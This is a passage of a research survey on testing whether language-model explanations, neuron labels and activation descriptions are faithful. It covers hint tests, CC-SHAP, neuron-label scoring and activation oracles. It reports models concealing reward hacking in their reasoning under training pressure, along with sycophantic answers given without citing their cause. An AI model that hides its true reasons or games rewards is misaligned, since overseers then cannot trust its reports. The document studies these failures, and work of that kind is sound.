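Explanations usually appeal to concepts such as age or debt, not to particular words. Matton and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, therefore compare the concepts that a model's explanations imply were influential with those that actually influence its answers. A tester lists the concepts in each question, changes them and measures how much the answer moves. Separately, a judge records which concepts the explanations present as reasons. For the loan model, the results might look like this:

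| Concept changed | Average fall in the probability of refusal | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 points | 5% |
| Existing debt | 30 points | 85% |
| Time in the job | 2 points | 90% |

In this invented example, a single faithfulness score would show the bank only that something is wrong, whereas the table shows that the explanations hide the model's reliance on age and exaggerate its reliance on time in the job. The bank could then stop using the model to compare applicants of different ages, or try to remove its reliance on age.

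*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Matton and colleagues found larger models did worse on their measure and that models were less faithful on ethical issues. It also criticises their method for changing one concept at a time, which can miss interactions between concepts, and for producing impossible cases. When the paper applied the method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting patients made no medical sense. A loan test could similarly produce a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job, and the model's decision about that applicant would be little guide to how it treats real ones.

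*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* looks for similar patterns in real records. For each feature, it compares how often an explanation misled all five readers when the feature changed and when it didn't. In predictions of people's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age made no difference. The models seemed to be describing their use of relevant facts poorly rather than hiding social bias. But this check could easily miss a small bias. The 3.7-percentage-point gap between religions that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions would change too few answers to mislead many readers.

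### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, requires no specially edited inputs and no judge. It compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. The contributions are Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a shared payout fairly. To estimate them, a program hides random parts of the input, records how the model's output probabilities change, and credits each token j with a share φⱼ, which may be negative. It then scales the shares so that their sizes add up to one:

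rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_N|)

The program repeats this for every token in the model's explanation and averages the results. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions.

Suppose age, time in the job and income contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a refusal. If they contribute 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation, the score is about 0.40. If they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.98.

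A serious weakness of CC-SHAP is that it ignores what the explanation says. For example, the applicant's age might lead the loan model both to refuse the loan and to write "new in the job" as its reason, because age and time in the job usually go together. The same tokens would then drive the answer and the explanation, so the false explanation would get a high score.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. Chat models mostly scored higher than the base models they came from. For example, on the sentence-pair task, the CC-SHAP score for explanations written after the answer rose from −0.08 for the base version of Mistral 7B to 0.18 for the chat version. Model size made no clear difference. More troublingly, the tests agreed little with each other. On the sentence-pair task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations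 that passed ranged from 1% on the hint test to 65% on the insertion test.

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, passed the hint test 100% of the time on the same task because the hints never changed its answers, and Parcalabescu and Frank counted an unchanged answer as a pass. Zaman and Srivastava left such cases out. A benchmark has to report how often the hints changed the answer, because otherwise readers can't distinguish a model that is unaffected by hints from one that follows them and says so in its explanations.

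### Testing the tests

When two tests give 1% and 65% for the same model, at least one measures faithfulness poorly. To find out which tests work, researchers need explanations they already know to be true or false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) obtained such explanations by editing models, an approach they call Causal Diagnosticity, in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*.

For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy of a model is given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy is given the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is a faithful explanation, and the same sentence with "lawyer" is unfaithful. A test earns 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0 if it scores it lower and 0.5 for a tie. The test's diagnosticity is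 its average over many such pairs, so random scores would give 0.5.

Four of the tests they compared damage the model's written reasoning and measure how far its confidence in the answer drops. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Filler Tokens replaces all of it with dots. If the reasoning mattered, confidence should fall. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer alone. The comparison covered two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on fact checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps:

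| Test | Lowest of eight scores | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Early Answering | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Only Filler Tokens beat chance for both models on every task, and only when it measured the change in confidence. A yes/no version, which checks whether the answer changes, scored between 0.44 and 0.50 for Qwen. This weakens an argument in the same researchers' hint study, which used a yes/no version of Filler Tokens, with a slightly different replacement for the reasoning, to show that many explanations that omit the hint are faithful by another standard.

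Filler Tokens may also succeed without detecting which explanation the model used. The dots that replace each explanation are almost the same, so the explanation that makes the model more confident in its answer scores higher. A model that has just learned that Rihanna is a researcher will naturally be more confident after an explanation containing "researcher" than after one containing "lawyer". It might be just as confident after reading some other fact that it treats as true but didn't use. The benchmark has no explanations based on such unused facts, although they are the ones most likely to mislead people.

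Simulatability looks useless here mostly because of how Zaman and Srivastava applied it. They had a smaller model predict the original answer, and both explanations point to "no", so a tie was almost inevitable. If the question had been "Is Rihanna a researcher?", the two explanations would have led to opposite predictions. The result therefore doesn't count against the tests on new inputs that Mayne and colleagues, among others, have used.

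The edits sometimes failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogies, which required them to accept a false capital city. That may be why CC-SHAP scored 0.32 for one model and 0.94 for the other on the analogies. The benchmark also works only for tests that can score an explanation someone else supplies. The insertion and hint tests need the model to write a new explanation after each change, so nobody has checked them this way.

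### What the scores mean

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests, including CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because faithfulness is about the computation inside the model, while the tests mostly compare its outputs. A model could use separate parts of its network for answers and explanations and still be consistent. It could even behave consistently while hiding a purpose that someone trained into it.

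They are right that passing such a test proves little, but the term "self-consistency" understates what changing the input can reveal. If raising the age turns a refusal into an approval, the tester has learned something about what drives the decision, whatever reasons the model gives. It also goes too far to call consistency necessary if that means every explanation must mention every hint, since an explanation can leave out a hint, and so fail the test, even though everything in it is true.

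Changing the input can't test claims about a model's intermediate steps, however. A loan model's explanation might be that it calculated the monthly payment and compared it with the applicant's income. Another model might make exactly the same decisions by a different method, and no set of applications would distinguish the two. Testing the explanation requires intervening inside the network. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching to compare the internal causes of a model's answer with those of its explanation, in models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the output. But an answer and its explanation can have the same causes even when the explanation is false, so this method has the same weakness as CC-SHAP.

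Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests only work when the model makes a mistake, such as giving in to a bad hint, and better models make fewer mistakes. Their paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes Anthropic's admission in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

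How soon hint tests run out of usable cases depends on the model and the hint. In Hase and Potts's experiments, one set of hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of questions and another set 16%. A thousand questions give 160 usable cases at 16%, but would give only ten at 1%, and those would probably be unusual. The objection also applies only to tests that depend on the model making mistakes. Even a good loan model should change its answer when an applicant's debts double, so a tester can still check whether its explanations mention debt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges this advantage of changing relevant facts, and its own test relies on it.

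Its alternative is to count predictive gain as faithfulness. The practical argument is that people mostly want explanations so they can predict what a model will do next. Older methods such as LIME and SHAP also explain a complicated model with a simpler one that matches its behaviour near a given input.

Researchers who follow Jacovi and Goldberg, and define faithfulness by the model's actual reasoning, can reply that good prediction is not sufficient, as the loan model's false explanation shows. But the two views overlap, because a prediction test that changes only the age would expose that explanation. Such a test is also a causal test, since it changes one input and checks whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the effect on the model's output.

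The choice of inputs therefore matters more than the choice of definition, at least for reasons that refer to the input. A predictive score summarizes well how useful a model's explanations are overall, but it is a poor test of whether one particular reason is true, because it averages over many cases and depends on what the reader already knows. It also does not settle claims about intermediate steps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested models with no obvious incentive to hide their reasons, so it leaves open how its results carry over to models that have one.

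### Training on the tests

Developers can also use these tests in training by rewarding explanations that pass. Hase and Potts do this in counterfactual simulation training. They add a hint to a question and show the model's reasoning to a second model, the monitor, which predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. If the monitor is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the hint's influence. Training then pushes the first model towards the rewritten version and away from the original.

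The score has to punish false confessions too, or a model could do well by blaming a hint every time. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches. A false alarm occurs when the monitor attributes an answer to a hint that had no effect. In a single small run with gpt-oss-20b, training on 800 questions for about two and a half hours raised G-mean from 0.47 to 0.82. Larger experiments with gpt-oss-120b, averaged over five runs, gave similar gains. On one data set, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%, raising G-mean from about 0.34 to 0.92.

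In one test question, a wife ate the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this was not a big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user without mentioning the suggestion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and gave the same sycophantic answer as before.

It is less clear whether the model has learned to report its reasons in general or only a certain kind of hint. The training carried over to new hints and new data sets, which suggests the model did more than memorise. But it helped little with hints against an option, such as a note in the question marking one answer as incorrect. For Qwen3 235B, the score on such hints rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on hints in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. Training on hints also didn't help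 with more general changes to the question. When Hase and Potts trained on general changes directly, scores improved slightly on two of the four data sets, but this was because the answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning.

A poorly designed reward can make explanations worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, whose results are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible thoughts,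 the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

Hase and Potts instead reward a model for accurately describing a hint's influence, whether or not it followed the hint, so it loses no reward by admitting that it did. In Google's run, the model lost reward for admitting to a shortcut but not for taking one silently. A developer who tracked only the words in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

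## Testing labels given to neurons and features

The usual way of scoring labels for neurons and features misses many false ones, even though they should be easy to catch. Such a label is a narrower claim than a reason given for a model's answer, and anyone with access to the network can record when the neuron or feature activates.

### Predicting activations from a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method set the pattern for later work:

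1. Run a large collection of texts through the network and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 some of the texts that activate the neuron most, along with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only this label to a simulator, also GPT-4, which predicts the activation at every token of ten texts. Five of these are among the neuron's top-activating texts and five are random.
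4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated. Only about 1,700 of the neurons, or 0.6%, had a label that scored at least 0.8. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a sample of 400 neurons, whose labels had an average score of 0.16.

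Predicting every token is expensive, so many researchers now use simpler tests. In detection, a model decides whether a text contains what the label describes. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and cheaper open models together cut costs about 150-fold. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini labels a neuron and then uses the label to judge which of 20 new texts activate it. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary network and 0.866 for neurons in one designed to be easier to interpret.

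### High scores for bad labels

Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use this example to show how a label that is too broad can get a perfect score. The five top texts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The error shows up only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. (The top texts might mention 2001 too, which would make the error easier to catch.)

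A label can also be too narrow. Suppose another neuron, labeled "the year 2000", has an activation of 10 on "2000" and 2 on every other year. Each of the five top texts contains "2000" once, and one random text contains "1987". With 64 tokens in each text, the correlation is still 0.996, although the label leaves out almost every year that activates the neuron.

Testing on random texts alone would remove the bias towards the strongest activations, but most random texts contain nothing relevant, so the tester needs a lot of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random texts than on the usual mixture of top-activating and random texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes testing the scoring method by checking whether the score falls when a label covers too little or too much. Many common methods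 fail this check, including scoring on the usual mixture.

The way a test is built can also reveal its answers. Chen looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating examples and 1.9 in the activating ones. A rule that counted the marks, given the number in the non-activating examples, was right 96.9% of the time without reading any labels, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read them.

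Llama 3.1 70B, one of the scorers, does not seem to have relied on the marks. When Chen rebuilt the examples so that the marks could not be used to find the answer, its accuracy hardly changed, while the counting rule's fell to chance. The original scores could not have shown this. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the label, and repeating the test with the labels shuffled between features. In a cleaner version of the simulation test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it must have been using the labels.

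Comparing scores between papers is risky even without such flaws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text collection, the model that writes the labels and the prompt wording together affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

### The observational test

Huang and colleagues turn a label into a claim that can be wrong in two ways. They treat it as a set of words and phrases, and test whether the neuron activates on all of them and on nothing else. "Years between 2000 and 2003" would cover "2000", "2001" and so on, but not "pizza". They then calculate:

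precision = activating inputs that fit the label ÷ all inputs that fit the label

recall = activating inputs that fit the label ÷ all inputs that activate the neuron

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. For example, if a neuron is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" but responds to only one of those years, a test with equal numbers of sentences about each year would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

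A tester has to look deliberately for both kinds of error. To check whether text that fits the label activates the neuron (precision), Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To check whether the label covers the text that activates the neuron (recall), they searched a large collection of texts for tokens that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They also checked the sentences by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

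In a test of 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8, the average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information. But they were wrong very often for labels that scored in the top 0.6%. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

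The original scores did not predict which of these labels were better, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is partly because all 300 labels had high original scores, which left little variation. The test may also be a little strict, since it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

Some labels are too vague to test like this. The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. The tester should decide what such a label covers before looking at the activations, because otherwise it is easy to stretch the label to fit them.

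### The intervention test

A neuron might activate on exactly the words its label describes and have no effect on what the model does with them. To test whether it has an effect, Huang and colleagues choose a task that depends on the labelled concept and that the model always gets right, then use activation patching to replace the neuron's activation with its activation from another input. They call this an interchange intervention.

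Suppose a neuron is labelled "years", and the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. To test the label, the tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and saves the neuron's activation, then runs the 2023 prompt again, replacing only that neuron's activation with the saved one. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays 2024, the neuron doesn't control it in this task.

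In general, let b be the base prompt, s the source prompt, and a(s) the neuron's activation on s. The intervention succeeds when:

output(b, with the neuron set to a(s)) = output(s)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which copying a neuron's activation from one prompt into the other gives the output that the neuron's label predicts. A tester can also swap a group of neurons at once, which is useful because a network usually spreads a concept over many neurons.

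Huang and colleagues grouped similar labels into broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and tried each concept on two tasks: converting miles into kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than random, but far worse than picking the neurons whose activations best separated the relevant tokens from others in the test prompts. This last method has an unfair advantage because it is tested on the same prompts it uses to select neurons. But the comparison with random neurons is fair, and it suggests that an engineer who used these labels to decide which neurons to edit would mostly be wasting time.

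Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing one neuron had the intended effect. A failed swap is weak evidence against an individual label, because other neurons may carry the same information. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found something similar for features. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and some of its features were strongly active for particular names. The model still completed 98% of the prompts correctly with fifteen of these features switched off at once. Among these features, the more selective ones tended to have less effect on the answer.

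### Describing what a feature does to the output

Labels based on activating texts can fail the intervention test for a simpler reason, which is that they only describe inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is most active on texts about business and competition. When they amplify it, the model writes more about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". "Competition in business" would be a fair description of its inputs, but anyone who steered with it on that basis would be surprised. (Choosing features for steering has further problems, which a later section covers.)

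Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe the output side. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. An explainer, GPT-4o mini, then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. This method takes very little compute because it needs only one multiplication and no texts. But it assumes that later layers don't change the feature's effect much, and it works worse in early layers.

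TokenChange measures a feature's effect on the model's output by intervention. It runs the model on 32 short random texts, runs it again with the feature set to a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. The explainer then describes the tokens whose scores changed most.

One method tests whether a description predicts both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. To test the first, another model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first five. To test the second, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while being steered with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge reads the three sets of texts and picks the one that best matches the description, so guessing would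 be right a third of the time.

Across features from several models, descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input side, while VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output side, often by large margins. Combining all three generally worked best on both sides. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also manually compared the descriptions based on activating texts with those from VocabProj for 100 features. The two were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear connection for 13%. For the rest, one was more general than the other or they described different parts of a larger idea.

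Output descriptions also helped activate features that researchers had considered dead because no text in the collection activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those tested inside its layers.

These tests are more lenient than those of Huang and colleagues. The description "the years 2000 and 2001" would easily pass the input test for a neuron that activates only on "2000", because some of the five sentences would mention 2000 and none of the neutral ones would. The output test only requires a description to fit the feature better than it fits two random features, so a vague description may be enough. Measuring precision and recall would improve the input test, and including features with similar effects among the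 wrong answers would improve the output test.

### Functions with a known description

None of this provides the correct label for a real neuron. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by testing explainers on more than 2,000 functions that they built themselves. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate neurons by having the language model Vicuna rate from 0 to 1 how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. For the concept of road transport, "car" gets 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero.

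The explainer can test the function on any input but cannot see its code. To score the explainer's description of a concept, an evaluator model reads the description and three words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", and picks the one that should activate the function. The evaluator answers ten such questions for each function.

GPT-4 was the best explainer tested, but it did not adequately describe 48% of the functions. On the imitation neurons, it scored 0.56 when it chose its own test words and 0.89 when people supplied ten, including two related to the concept. Its own first choices tended to be words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a concept such as arachnids. It also tended to miss exceptions, for example when a function returned every country's capital except in one part of the world.

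The score depends heavily on how strict the test is. For the functions that rearrange letters, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4 scored 0.23 when it had to write code that reproduced the functions exactly. A description can evidently be good enough for picking the right answer out of three and still get the details wrong.

Built functions let the tester hide an exception and see whether the explainer finds it, which is impossible with a neuron nobody understands. But they are much simpler than real neurons. Each imitation neuron responds to one or two concepts that someone could name in advance, and it reads single words without context. A real neuron may respond to a mixture of concepts that has no good name. An explainer may also easily guess Vicuna's concept of "road transport" because both models learned from similar text. The imitation neurons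 aren't part of a larger network, so they can't be used to test whether a label describes a neuron's effect on the network's output.

FIND's ground truth is slightly unreliable. Vicuna gave an average score of 0.85 to words that people had chosen as related to a concept, and 0.08 to unrelated words. The evaluator is also a version of Vicuna, so it may share some of these errors. FIND is most useful for ruling out bad explainers. An explainer that cannot find "road transport" in a clean function is unlikely to do better with a real neuron, but one with a high score may still do badly on real neurons.

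### Labels for untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same problem, because many produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

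The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for information in a model's activations. A probe could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, using any layer of the trained language model BERT. But at every layer, its results were not statistically distinguishable from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. They had Llama 3.1 70B label the features and score the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced the input with random noise, so that a repeated word no longer gave the network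 the same input each time, the scores fell nearly to chance.

The labels for the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates on "however" and little else. The label "the word 'however'" would be accurate, but it would describe the input text rather than anything the network had learned.

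To run this control on a new labelling method:

1. Choose the measure in advance, for example the average label score of 100 randomly chosen features.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights. Heap and colleagues drew these from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on every copy, including training the autoencoder, finding the top texts, and writing and scoring the labels.
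4. Count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of such copies) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose the trained network scores 0.80. If one of 20 random copies also reaches 0.80, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If none does, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The size of the difference also matters. If every random copy scored 0.78 and guessing would give 0.50, the result would be significant, but training would account for only 0.02 of the network's 0.30 advantage over guessing.

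If the p-value is high, the score is not evidence that anything was learned, though individual labels may still be right. A low p-value suggests that training affected the features, but it does not show that the labels describe them correctly or that the model uses them. Checking either of these still requires the observational and intervention tests.

The choice of random network also affects the result. Randomising the whole network removes everything it has learned. Keeping the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its first activation, tests whether the later layers add anything to what the embeddings already provide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained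 ones. The similar scores raise doubts about whether the features are the network's own, even if the network has learned a lot.

The control can take a lot of computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so training 20 random copies would take about ten days. Labelling individual neurons avoids this training time because it needs no autoencoder.

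It is also worth checking how simple the features are. Heap and colleagues measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the texts that activate it most. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in later layers, even where the label scores were almost the same as for the trained models.

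## Testing descriptions of a model's internal states

A label for a neuron or feature covers many texts, so a tester can look for texts that contradict it. An activation description covers the target model's state at one point in one text, which leaves much less to check it against. The model that writes the description can also fill in details by guessing. If the activation shows that the text is a loan application, for example, the writing model can use general information about loans to produce a plausible account of which factors the bank's model is using. Most tests of activation descriptions are designed to separate such guesses from what the activation contains.

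### How an activation becomes text

Patchscopes, LatentQA, activation oracles and NLAs all insert an activation from the target model into an explainer, usually a copy of the target, which then writes about it. They differ in how the explainer learns to do this.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. Its explainer needs no training if it is the same model as the target. The tester gives the explainer an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", replaces its activation at one token with the target's, and reads the completion. Pan and colleagues created LatentQA, a set of training questions about activations. For example, they tell a target model to talk about quantum mechanics and record its activations in the conversation that follows. They then train the explainer to answer questions about the conversation from the activations alone, and they know the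 right answers because they wrote the instruction. Activation oracles learn the same way from about a million examples, which also include yes/no classification and predicting the words around an activation.

An NLA needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two models, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, by repeating four steps:

1. Record an activation h from one layer of the target model as it reads a text. The layer is usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
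2. Give h to the verbaliser, a copy of the target, which writes a description.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the chosen one, which produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to close estimates.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the activation and its estimate:

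loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's estimates give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

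An unprepared copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries and is instructed to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This training alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty in later training keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries. Without the summaries, the descriptions in some early runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising, because the loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true.

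### Comparing descriptions with the input text

A description that contains only what a reader could get from the input text reveals nothing about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with a simple control. They gave a model the input text and the question, but no activation. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives the average share of correct answers over six kinds of question:

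| What answers the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from the text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| An explainer trained on LatentQA, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The scoring was lenient toward Patchscopes, which produced one output for each layer of the explainer and got credit if any output contained the answer. With Llama 3, the explainer trained on LatentQA did beat the text-only model on both kinds of question about athletes, so activations may help a little in some cases.

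Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. When Llama 3 answered from the rebuilt text, it again averaged 0.64. An explainer could therefore do just as well by working out the input text and then answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call text inversion.

This becomes a problem when the two models have learned different facts. Suppose the input mentions Alice, and the tester asks which country the target model associates with her. If the explainer has learned a country for her and the target hasn't, the right answer is that the target associates no country with her. In a test built on such mismatches, Li and colleagues found that explainers often answered with facts they had learned themselves. An auditor who asks whether a model has learned how to make a poison could therefore get a yes that is true only of the explainer.

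The result counts against the benchmarks more than the methods, because a test that can be answered from the text alone can't show that a method provides information beyond the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of what NLA descriptions contain. They use these tests to compare NLAs, mostly at different stages of training.

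A better test is to ask about something that isn't in the text, so that rebuilding the text wouldn't help. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, use the secret-word game, in which a target model hints at a word it never writes and an activation oracle has to name that word. They use 20 words, each with its own target model, and record the activations while the target reads a prompt such as "Hint me". Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and how it had to answer.

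In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for facts that a model picks up but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model answered either from the text or from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

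Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. The facts were in the text, but Qwen was bad at stating them. An auditor with a stronger model to read the transcripts would have gained little from the NLA here. Some of Qwen's gain may also come from the NLA's training, if the summaries taught the verbaliser to comment on things like period and style. Training another copy of Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as input, would help to show how much of the gain came from that training.

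### What AObench controls for

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) released AObench, a set of eleven tests designed to make text inversion less useful. In several tests, the oracle must answer questions about things the target hasn't written, such as whether the target is about to abandon its line of reasoning or which answer it would give if interrupted and made to answer. Others check whether the oracle invents details or gives answers too vague to be proved wrong.

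One test uses activations from identical words in different contexts. For example, "so the bank should" might follow either a strong loan application or a weak one. An oracle that only recognises the words will give the same answer both times, so different answers are good evidence that it uses more than the words at the activation's position. They don't fully rule out text inversion, because the activation may also carry traces of the earlier application that the oracle could use to answer.

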